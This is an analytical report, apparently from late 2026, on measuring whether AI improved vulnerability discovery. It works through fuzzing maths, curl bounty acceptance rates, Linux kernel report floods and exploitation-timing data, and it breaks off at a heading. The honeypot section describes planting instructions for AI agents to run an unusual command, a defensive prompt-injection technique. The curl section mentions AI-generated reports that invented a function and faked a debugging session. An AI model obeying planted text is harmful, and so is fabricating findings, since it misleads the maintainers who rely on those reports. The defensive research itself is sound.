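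The reason is that flaws differ enormously in how easily a random input triggers them. For a simple fuzzer without coverage feedback, the expected number of different flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where pᵢ is the probability that a single input triggers flaw i, and the sum runs over all the flaws in the program. The term (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that all n inputs miss that flaw.

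Suppose one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in ten million the second, one in a hundred million the third, and so on. Testing a hundred million inputs will find 2.7 of these flaws on average, a billion will find 3.7, and ten billion will find 4.7. Each additional flaw requires ten times as many inputs in total, so finding ten more would take ten billion times as many.

Discoveries in unchanged code should therefore dwindle if computing power stays constant. In the example, a fuzzer that finds one new flaw between its first and tenth months won't find the next until about month 100. If discoveries hold steady or rise while the code and computing power stay the same, the search must have improved. The improvement could come from AI or from a better conventional fuzzer, but it would have to be large, since a hundredfold increase in machines would add only two flaws.

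Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by compressing the timestamps of ordinary fuzzing runs, as if many machines had done the same work in less time. This assumes perfect coordination, so they expect that more machines would be needed in practice. But *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports experiments in which well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines. Even so, a speed-up of a few times would barely offset exponential growth in the number of machines needed.

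The rate at which discoveries decline should also help distinguish a more inventive searcher from a faster one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the number of new flaws found per week as falling with time t in proportion to t^(−α), where a small α represents a creative tester who keeps finding flaws after the easy ones are gone. The number found in week 100 is a hundredth of the number found in week 1 if α is 1, and a tenth if α is 0.5. An AI that works ten times faster than people but has the same α finds more flaws every week, but the number declines just as steeply. A slower decline would suggest that AI can find kinds of flaws that earlier searchers missed.

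### Flaws that survived years of searching

Analysts can look for severe flaws in old code that both fuzzers and people had already searched thoroughly, since they can't hold code, projects and machine time constant in a crash count. New code and new projects can't explain such finds, and slightly more computing power is unlikely to.

OpenSSL provides the clearest case. On 27 January 2026 its developers announced twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the company AISLE's AI system had found the previous autumn and winter. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL itself, inherited from the software it grew out of. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE as saying that fuzzers had run on the code for millions of processor-hours and that teams including Google's had audited it for over two decades. OpenSSL rated the worst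 flaw as high severity, and the US standards institute NIST gave it 9.8 out of 10. The developers adopted the AI's proposed patches for five of the twelve flaws.

AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE identifiers. OpenSSL gets so few CVE records that one new finder can account for most of them, so the change is easy to see but might reflect a single company's decision to concentrate on OpenSSL. It is still stronger evidence than an equal jump in a neglected program, because OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers, according to GitHub, and more people had probably tried to break it than almost any other software. AISLE's announcement came ten weeks before that of Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the year's surge in CVE records came after both.

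Fuzzing can run for years and still miss much of a project's code. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. GStreamer had only two fuzzers, which ran about 19% of its code. Some projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz fail to build, so it can't test them at all. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that Ubuntu's standard document viewers include by default. OSS-Fuzz had tested the PDF software those viewers use but left out DjVuLibre.

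Fuzzers also miss some flaws no matter how long they run. One flaw in the libxml2 library requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte. A flaw in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually allow each attempt well under a second. GitHub also gives a made-up example in which a web server crashes only if one field equals exactly 4,312. The fuzzer runs the faulty function 1,910 times without a crash, although a person reading the code could spot the division by zero.

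For this reason, any new way of searching will probably turn up some old flaws at first, as OSS-Fuzz did in ImageMagick without any AI. Some of the flaws that AI finds by reading code may be ones that fuzzers could never reach. But human auditors can also read code, so this explanation is weaker for software like OpenSSL, which experts had examined repeatedly. Lbath and colleagues give their highest grade for correctness only to systems that are as accurate as experts in code of this kind. By their dating, Mythos Preview was the first to earn it, in May 2026.

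### Using a flaw's age as an indicator

A single library can't serve as an indicator, so an analyst needs a measure that covers more software. The best available is the age of newly reported bugs. The 6- to 11-fold rise in severe bugs at least ten years old is based on this measure. Lbath and colleagues count a bug's age from the release that introduced it to the fix. They were able to do this for Linux, Windows, open-source packages and some other software with dated releases.

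A rough calculation can separate that rise from the general surge. Based on the monthly totals and the share of severe flaws, about three times as many records were rated high or critical in July 2026 as in an average month of 2025, and about five times as many in October. After accounting for this growth, a roughly twofold rise specific to old bugs remains. The estimate assumes that records for software with dated releases grew at the same pace as those for other software. This may be wrong, because the bugs of known age come disproportionately from the Linux kernel.

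Ten years is a sensible threshold, at least for the kernel. Half of the bugs that syzbot finds have been in the code for more than 51 days, and a quarter for more than 291 days, so a year-old kernel bug is not unusual. A bug that was ten years old in 2026 had been there for as long as syzbot had existed, though syzbot may never have tested that part of the kernel, since its developers were still extending it to whole new areas in 2025.

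Counting only fixed bugs probably understates the number of old ones. In 2025, kernel developers fixed 52% of the bugs that were no more than a week old when syzbot found them, but only 24% of those that were over a year old. Old flaws that AI finds may also take longer to get fixed. Some recent kernel records also don't have a severity score yet, so the latest figures for severe bugs could still rise.

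A flaw's age is a stand-in for how hard people have searched for it, and OSS-Fuzz's daily coverage reports allow a more direct check. When someone reports a severe flaw in an enrolled project, an analyst can look up whether fuzzers had been running the faulty lines, and for how long. Finding a flaw in lines that fuzzers had run every day for five years is better evidence of a new ability than finding a 20-year-old flaw in a file that no harness ever reached.

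## Bug bounty acceptance rates and maintainers' reports

In a bug bounty, someone who knows the code judges each reported flaw. The best-documented case is curl, which has an estimated thirty billion installations and transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, has published figures on its security reports for years. According to his *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), the maintainers typically took 36 hours to conclude that a report described a real security problem.

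The acceptance rate on its own is a poor guide to AI capability. At curl, it fell by two thirds in 2025, while AI systems were improving. In 2026 it only returned to its old level, although the project was receiving reports of real flaws about eight times as fast as before. The number of confirmed flaws was a much better guide.

### What counts as an accepted report

Between April 2019 and October 2024, the curl bounty received 477 reports. The maintainers confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, classed 92 as ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, and rejected 311, with one still open. The acceptance rate was therefore 15% for vulnerabilities alone, or 35% if ordinary bugs count too. The choice matters even more for the AI-assisted reports of 2026:

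| Reports to curl | Number | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 15% | 35% |
| 2026, typical | hundreds | 15–16% | nearly 60% |
| Scan with Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 91% |

The typical figures for 2026 combine the vulnerability rate from Stenberg's April post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) with the year's average share of ordinary bugs, about 43% according to his *curl on OSS-Scanner*. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws, had a slightly lower vulnerability rate than the outside researchers of earlier years. But 41 of its 45 reports described a real problem, a far higher share than those researchers achieved. Stenberg thought the reports were good but much too often classed bugs as vulnerabilities, a mistake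 human reporters often make too.

Duplicates can change the rate just as much. Suppose 100 reports include 16 real flaws and 20 duplicates of those flaws. The acceptance rate is 16% if duplicates count as failures, 20% if the analyst leaves them out, and 36% if they count as successes.

Some published acceptance rates count only closed reports and omit those still under review. During a surge in reports, this probably makes the rate look too low at first, because maintainers can dismiss the worst reports within minutes but may need to read code and build a test to confirm a good one.

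A public tracker may not give enough detail to calculate an acceptance rate. The security firm Trail of Bits, for example, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported to open-source projects and 466 merged fixes. But 1,357 of the reports have the status "reported + confirmed", which covers both accepted reports and those awaiting a verdict, so the acceptance rate could be 23% or anything higher.

The acceptance rate also depends on who judges the findings. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, according to Lbath and colleagues. The same model's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. If each finding had a 90.6% chance of being real, the chance that one or none of the five was real would be below 0.1%. Either the model does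 much worse on curl's well-tested code or the maintainers are stricter than the firms. Strictness probably played a part, because three of the rejected findings described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

### How curl's rate collapsed

The curl bug bounty's acceptance rate stayed slightly above 15% for years. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it began to fall in the second half of 2024 and dropped below 5% in 2025.

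The decline in the confirmation rate had started by spring 2025, but it was not yet visible in the running total. That spring Stenberg, posting as bagder (2025), gave new totals of 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, which was still 15%. Of the 43 reports added since October, only five (12%) were confirmed vulnerabilities.

Stenberg mainly blamed "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that people had generated with a language model and not checked. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that named a function that didn't exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. In July 2025 Stenberg put slop at about 20% of the year's submissions. By February 2026 the estimate was 30 to 70%, though Stenberg warned in the slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) that the exact share was hard to assess. AI may also have misled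 the people who sent many of the other bad reports, but less obviously.

Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg also worried that tired maintainers would reject real reports. If they did, the slop reduced the number of confirmed flaws as well as the share of reports that were confirmed.

The bounty confirmed about 0.9 vulnerabilities a month between October 2024 and the end of January 2026, only slightly fewer than the 1.1 a month before. Its total rose from 73 to 87 over that period. The number of reports had more than doubled, but nearly all the additional ones were wrong or described ordinary bugs.

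Curl was also unusual among open-source programmes that paid for reports of flaws. HackerOne, which hosted its bounty, compared it with others and found that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or declined slightly over the same year. Stenberg suspected that money attracted the bad reports, but the other programmes also paid, so money can't be the whole explanation.

### Better AI can lower the rate

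Imagine a project that receives 100 reports a quarter from experienced researchers, 16 of them about real flaws. A new AI model then allows novices to join in. They send 300 reports, of which three describe real flaws. The project now learns of 19 flaws instead of 16, an increase of 19%, but its acceptance rate has dropped from 16% to

19 / 400 = 4.75%.

The model has helped people find three flaws they would otherwise have missed, yet the rate suggests that something has gone badly wrong.

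The rate falls because it measures the average report, whereas a capability jump is a change in what the best systems can do. Of 886 closed reports from XBOW, an autonomous AI agent, HackerOne programmes had judged 72% genuine by around June 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. On the same platform, about 5% of the reports to curl were genuine in the first half of 2025. Part of the gap must come from the targets, since curl has fewer easy flaws than most software. But XBOW's results showed that an AI system could produce hundreds of valid reports at a time when the figures for curl suggested that AI produced mostly rubbish.

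By February 2026, when slop was at its worst, the curl project had fixed more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed and skilled people had found using AI tools. Some of these tools came from companies such as AISLE and ZeroPath. An analyst who tracked each major finder separately would therefore have noticed the improvement sooner than one who tracked the average.

Where such records aren't available, the acceptance rate can only be interpreted alongside the number of reports. If reports double and the rate halves, as roughly happened at curl in 2025, people are reporting the same number of real flaws as before. If the rate holds instead, they are reporting twice as many. A rate that rises while reports decline may only mean that a project has got better at keeping bad reports out.

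Even with both figures, comparing one programme with another is risky. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. This gap may come from who submits reports and what they checked beforehand, so changes within one programme are more informative.

### Better models, or no more money?

Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the payments might not make much difference. According to the 25 February post announcing a return to HackerOne, the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". HackerOne became the official channel again on 1 March, but without payments.

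In April Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities, and that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

Ending the payments could have raised the acceptance rate without any improvement in AI, by driving away people who sent junk reports in the hope of a reward. If that had been the only change, curl would still have received about 0.9 reports of real flaws a month. At a 15% acceptance rate, that would mean six reports a month in total, but curl was getting more than thirty.

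The change of platform explains even less. It may have contributed to the low number of reports in February, but from March the reports went to the same platform as in 2025, and the results were very different.

Reports to other projects also improved at about the same time. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, one project's decision about payments is unlikely to have improved reports to all the others.

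Ending payments may well have helped reduce low-quality reports to curl, and nobody knows what the rate would have been if the bounty had continued. But ending payments can't explain why people found so many more real flaws. Better AI tools are the most likely reason, though more people were almost certainly using them to search for flaws, too.

The share of reports describing ordinary bugs also points to better tools. It rose from 19% in the years up to 2024 to about 43% in 2026, while the share describing no real problem fell from 65% to roughly 40%. An analyst who looked only at vulnerabilities would have concluded that report quality had only returned to its earlier level.

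### When the change became visible

The count of confirmed flaws gave a clear signal sooner than the rate could. With thirty reports a month and a true acceptance rate of 15%, the standard error of the monthly rate is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 30) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. A month at 9% or 21% would be quite normal. At the volumes of 2024, collecting even 100 reports took more than a year.

Curl usually releases a new version every eight weeks and publishes the vulnerabilities fixed in it at the same time. At the old rate of about one vulnerability a month, each version would fix about two. Under a Poisson model, a version would fix six or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Stenberg expected at least six for the version due at the end of April, which suggested that the rate had risen but didn't prove it. The 24 June version fixed 18, a project record (Stenberg, 2026) and too many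 to explain by chance. The maintainers knew about the increase earlier because they had been reading the reports.

According to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. That is almost eight a month, compared with 0.9 a month between October 2024 and January 2026. A few came from scans that the project had agreed to, such as OSS Scanner's, but far too few to account for the increase.

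Most of these flaws were minor. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had not had a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The next one came in September, when an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The curl project brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

The curl series became harder to use later in the year because the maintainers changed their procedures to cope with the workload. They accepted no reports in July, so a zero for that month would not be evidence about AI. They had feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg wrote in an email of 8 August 2026 that only seven had arrived in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability.

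Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. If someone sends one to HackerOne anyway, the maintainers close it as "informative" and ask the sender to resubmit it. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the acceptance rate calculated from HackerOne's records will collapse a second time, for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports.

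The maintainers have also begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI models try combinations of options that no real user would choose and report the result as a security flaw. OSS Scanner's 11% in November is therefore partly due to this stricter standard. The maintainers can only be so strict, because another issuer could assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability that curl had refused.

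### What the kernel maintainers saw

The Linux kernel's security team, which receives reports through a private mailing list, went through similar stages. Willy Tarreau, who works on the list, described them in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April. He said that about two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the past year this had risen to around ten a week, and the additional reports were all slop. Since the beginning of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had needed to bring in more maintainers.

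These are rough estimates by someone doing the work, but they imply an increase of perhaps ten to twenty times in two years, which is too large to be explained by faulty memory. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Greg Kroah-Hartman, another member of the team, gave a lower figure for slop in 2025, about one invented AI report a week. The figures may differ because Tarreau counted all worthless reports and Kroah-Hartman counted only the invented ones.

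Maintainers disagree about when the reports improved. In a discussion in late March, hanno (2026), a vulnerability researcher who admits to a bias against AI, recalled hearing of isolated valuable reports early in the year and then a very recent surge. Kroah-Hartman replied, "It is real". A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, saw the quality of reports jump in late 2025. Tarreau dated the change to the start of 2026, and Stenberg dated it to about March.

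The dates may differ because people started using their tools on different projects at different times. All of them fall before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the announcement can't have caused the first wave of good reports. Some of these reports could have come from people with early access to the model, but the wide range of projects and reporters suggests that models already on sale were good enough to produce such reports.

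Many reports were still incorrect. Later in 2026, Kroah-Hartman told an audience in *LLMs and the kernel security process* that even the best models were wrong a quarter of the time.

The kernel team also noticed a new pattern of different people reporting the same bug at almost the same time. In *Documentation*, a May exchange on the kernel mailing list, Tarreau (2026) put the rate at about one duplicate a day, with some bugs reported three times. Tarreau had also asked a model running on a local machine to search the kernel's networking code for one type of bug. Without hints, it found one that someone else had recently published.

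Such coincidences used to be rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. In May, between 10% and 20% of reports to the kernel list were duplicates, assuming the list was still getting five to ten reports a day, and the duplicates often arrived within days of the first report. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that widely available tools had become able to find many kernel bugs.

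Duplicates are therefore a sign of how far an ability has spread. A laboratory with a uniquely capable model would produce none, because nobody else could find the same flaws. A rise in duplicates will therefore usually come after the capability jump. Duplicates can also increase without any new ability if many people run the same tool on the same code. Stenberg adds that whenever curl announces fixes, people feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes, so many of them search the same few places.

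On 17 May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*). The project began sending bugs found with AI to its public lists instead. Its new documentation says that most bugs reported to the security team were ordinary bugs (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). Counting messages on the private list can't extend Tarreau's figures past this change, because a drop could simply mean that people were following the new rules.

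## Attack data and the time from disclosure to exploitation

CVE records, crash reports and bounty decisions come mostly from people who want flaws fixed. Attackers also search for flaws, and if AI made them much better at it, they should exploit more flaws or start sooner after a flaw becomes public. In 2026 they exploited more flaws, but the time from disclosure to exploitation hardly changed. Attack data are a weak guide to AI capability because attackers rarely need new flaws and try to hide the ones they use.

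### How an attack gets onto a list

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Security companies keep longer lists. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws, compared with 82 in CISA's catalogue, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495.

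CISA's catalogue leaves out many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck puts vulnerable machines on the internet as decoys and watches for attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

VulnCheck's list depends on which security firms are watching which software. The WordPress security firms Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report attacks on 90 of the 495 flaws, while CISA was first for 19. Exploited flaws became much more common from 2024, and VulnCheck links this to WordPress security firms issuing many more CVE records for plugins. Nearly every entry on the list has a CVE record, so issuers' habits also affect attack counts.

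Incident investigations are the third source. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, spent more than 500,000 hours on them in 2025. Investigators can sometimes work out how an intruder got in, but only if someone notices the break-in while the evidence still exists. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, while some intruders stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

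Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that Google's count of 14 zero-days in routers and other devices at the edge of a network in 2025 is probably too low, because such devices usually can't run monitoring software. Yearly totals can also change when investigators discover past attacks. Some counts rise because a single attack needs more flaws than before. Zero-days in phones rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because attackers were chaining three or more together in a single attack.

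### More flaws under attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows the clearest increase. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Zero-days, which Google defines here as flaws exploited before a patch is available, rose from 8 to 11 a month. Flaws first exploited after a patch came out therefore rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month.

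Google attributes the increase to fast attacks on high-risk flaws that were already public. In February, for example, attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI agent from the company Hacktron had found. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more joined within a week. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and work out what the patch fixed. But attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

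Woollacott calls the increase in zero-days marginal, which seems too dismissive. Eleven a month would be 132 in a year, and Google's previous record was 100, in 2023. Better detection could explain some of the difference.

VulnCheck found a smaller change. It counted 495 exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVE records grew by 45%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, but the timing of those attacks shifted much as it did in Google's data. Attackers first exploited 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, nearly as many as the 80 in all of 2025. Attacks on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent.

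VulnCheck also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck says roughly matches the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. The two percentages aren't really comparable. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities added to the list in six months, whatever their age, divided by the number of CVE records published in those months. The 1.3% is the share of one fixed group exploited so far.

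The percentage rests on only 14 cases, so chance alone could put it between about 0.7% and 2.2%. It may also rise, because several large AI bug-hunting programmes started only in April or May, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). More importantly, it mostly covers flaws that defenders found and reported. If a criminal used AI to find a flaw and then exploited it, the flaw would probably be recorded as an ordinary zero-day with no mention of AI.

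### Before the patch or after the record?

Mandiant estimates that the average time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch. Lbath and colleagues found that CISA listed vulnerabilities a median of 2 to 5 days after the CVE record in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. The two results are compatible because Mandiant measures the time between the patch and the first attack, while Lbath and colleagues measure the time between the CVE record and the CISA listing.

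In a made-up example with five flaws, the patch and the CVE record for each flaw come out on the same day, which is day 0.

| Flaw | First known attack | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|
| A | day −30 | day 1 |
| B | day −9 | day 0 |
| C | day −2 | day 3 |
| D | day 1 | day 4 |
| E | day 5 | day 12 |
| Mean | −7 | 4 |
| Median | −2 | 3 |

Mandiant's method gives −7 days, and the method of Lbath and colleagues gives 3 days. Much of the gap comes from the end date. Mandiant counts to the first known attack, which can happen long before anyone but the attacker knows of the flaw. Lbath and colleagues count to the date CISA lists the flaw. CISA has to learn of an attack before it can list the flaw, and it usually lists it after the record is public.

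Including attacks that came before the patch also makes a large difference. Without flaws A, B and C, the mean time to the first attack would be 3 days instead of −7. Mandiant includes such attacks. In *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), matthewnichols, a community manager for Google's security forum, writes that attackers exploited 97 of 138 flaws from 2023 before a patch existed, so the median for that year must have been negative. Yet the mean was five days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, so attackers must have exploited some of the other flaws much later.

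The starting date matters whenever the patch and the record come out on different days. If the record for flaw C had appeared five days before the patch, the first attack would have come two days before the patch but three days after the record.

Very late attacks affect the mean far more than the median. If attackers first exploit a sixth flaw 401 days after its patch, the mean rises from −7 to 61 days, while the median rises only from −2 to −0.5. The same thing happens in real data. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 for the time until CISA listed a flaw in 2025.

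Lbath and colleagues exclude late attacks by counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record. They also leave out records less than 90 days old. VulnCheck has no such cut-off, which is why its median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. About 30% of its flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. If VulnCheck counted only attacks within 31 days of publication, the median would be the day of publication or earlier.

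The lack of a cut-off also makes VulnCheck's trend misleading. Its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which the company describes as faster exploitation. But the share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days rose only from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of the list to 30%. The surge in CVE records could have caused that drop by giving attackers more new flaws to attack, even if they got no faster.

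Tracking older flaws for longer than recent ones can exaggerate a trend even more. According to Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, the average time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. If Flashpoint sorts flaws by the year they became public, late attacks had years to raise the 2020 average, but at most a few months after the end of 2025 to raise that year's average.

Mandiant's data on the mean time from disclosure to exploitation is poor evidence that AI has sped up attacks. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. It then reached −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The drop from 2024 to 2025 may not mean much, because investigators often lack exact dates. In the 2023 data, some first attacks were dated only to the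 month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

The steady median that Lbath and colleagues found is better evidence about speed, because it treats each year alike. But the series covers only records published up to mid-July 2026, before the downloadable GLM 5.3 came out in August, so it can't show what attackers did with that model.

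### Why attack data react weakly to better AI

An attacker needs only one way into a network, and it doesn't have to be a software flaw. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits accounted for 32% of intrusions. Other intruders tricked employees over the phone or used access that another group had already gained. A software company that uses AI to find a thousand flaws may publish a record of each, but a criminal group with the same flaws might use one and save the rest.

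Attackers can often do as well with old flaws as with new ones. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. While so many known flaws remain unfixed, criminals have little reason to spend money on finding new ones.

Attackers also hide what they have found. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. In 2025, criminals were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and Charrier and colleagues describe suspicious activity as early as 10 July. If the 312-day average still held, a flaw that attackers discovered with AI in the summer of 2026 might not appear in any catalogue until 2027.

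Counting published exploit code doesn't solve this problem. VulnCheck reported that about a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. It counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Exploit code also hasn't started to appear sooner. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from the CVE record to the first public exploit was 5 days in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in earlier years.

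Lbath and colleagues see two possible explanations for the unchanged time to attack, and the records are consistent with both. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues miss.

Attackers could use AI to move faster. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours of seeing public patches. GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out. Some criminals have already used AI. In May, The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported that Google had stopped a group from using the exploit in a mass attack. Lbath and colleagues also cite a September report of AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. But they found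 no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI.

If attackers are slow to adopt AI, the number of recorded attacks will rise when they do adopt it, and the timing of that rise will reflect adoption rather than a jump in capability. If defenders are keeping up, the time from disclosure to exploitation may never change much, however capable the models become.

### Decoys that look for AI agents

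Honeypots could help separate the two explanations. A honeypot is a decoy computer that exists only to attract attackers, so its operator can watch an attack directly instead of waiting for a victim to report it. Lbath and colleagues cite a case from October 2026 in which Amazon's MadPot honeypots recorded attempts to exploit a PHP flaw before it was publicly disclosed.

A normal honeypot shows which flaw an attacker used but not whether the attacker was an AI agent. To find out, the operator could plant text on the machine telling the reader to run a harmless but unusual command. A simple script would ignore the text and a person would probably be suspicious, but a language model might run the command. Response times also help, because a script can answer almost instantly, a person needs time to read and type, and a model will often fall somewhere in between.

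Even a good test for AI agents could produce mostly false alarms, because agents may be a tiny share of visitors. Suppose a network of honeypots records a million sessions, of which 50 involve AI agents, and the test wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The test would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 50 correct ones. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all the false alarms if the two tests didn't make the same mistakes.

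If the time to attack stayed the same while such honeypots recorded many more AI agents, defenders would probably be keeping up. If the honeypots recorded hardly any, slow adoption would be the more likely explanation. Either result would show how widely attackers use AI, not how capable the AI is.

The operator could measure capability by making some decoys harder to enter than others. One decoy might have an old flaw with a public exploit, another might have a recently patched flaw with no public exploit, and a third might have a flaw that the operator planted and told nobody about. An agent that broke in through the planted flaw would almost certainly have discovered it on its own.

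Honeypots mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet, so they would miss a group that chose specific targets. More capable models may also be better at recognising decoys and ignoring planted instructions. A fall in detections could then mean either that fewer attackers were using AI or that the attackers' models had improved.

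## Reporting lags, undisclosed finds and revised figures

A flaw often becomes public only three or four months after someone reports it, so a count of published flaws mostly reflects older discoveries. Statisticians can correct for a stable delay, but they need to know when each flaw was found, and CVE records rarely include that date. The delay will also change, because Anthropic will shorten its disclosure limits in January 2027.

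### From discovery to severity score

A researcher who finds a severe flaw may spend a week confirming it before reporting it through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro. The programme passes researchers' finds on to software vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix, compared with the customary 90. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

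If the vendor takes 107 days, it releases the fix on 23 June, and the CVE record should follow within three days. The issuer could have reserved the identifier at almost any time before then. If the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes another six weeks to add a severity score, a count based on NVD scores won't include the flaw until early August, five months after its discovery.

Other vendors are faster. Chrome's median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. The Zero Day Initiative's median for the latest quarter was 148 days, which may also indicate a slowdown, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

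All these medians exclude unfixed flaws, which are common when finders report in bulk. By October 2026, vendors had fixed 94% of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep reported. Maintainers had fixed only 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent them without an outside review. Lbath and colleagues warn that such programmes also differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the way of reporting may not explain the difference in fix rates.

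Many vendors also release fixes in batches on a fixed day. If fixes become ready at an even pace, they wait half the interval on average, which is about 45 days with quarterly releases and 15 with monthly ones. A vendor that switches from quarterly to monthly releases will therefore publish some flaws sooner without finding any more. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle's monthly update for July 2026 fixed 1,449 flaws, a company record. That release could have supplied up to 15% of the CVE records published that month.

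### The scoring backlog

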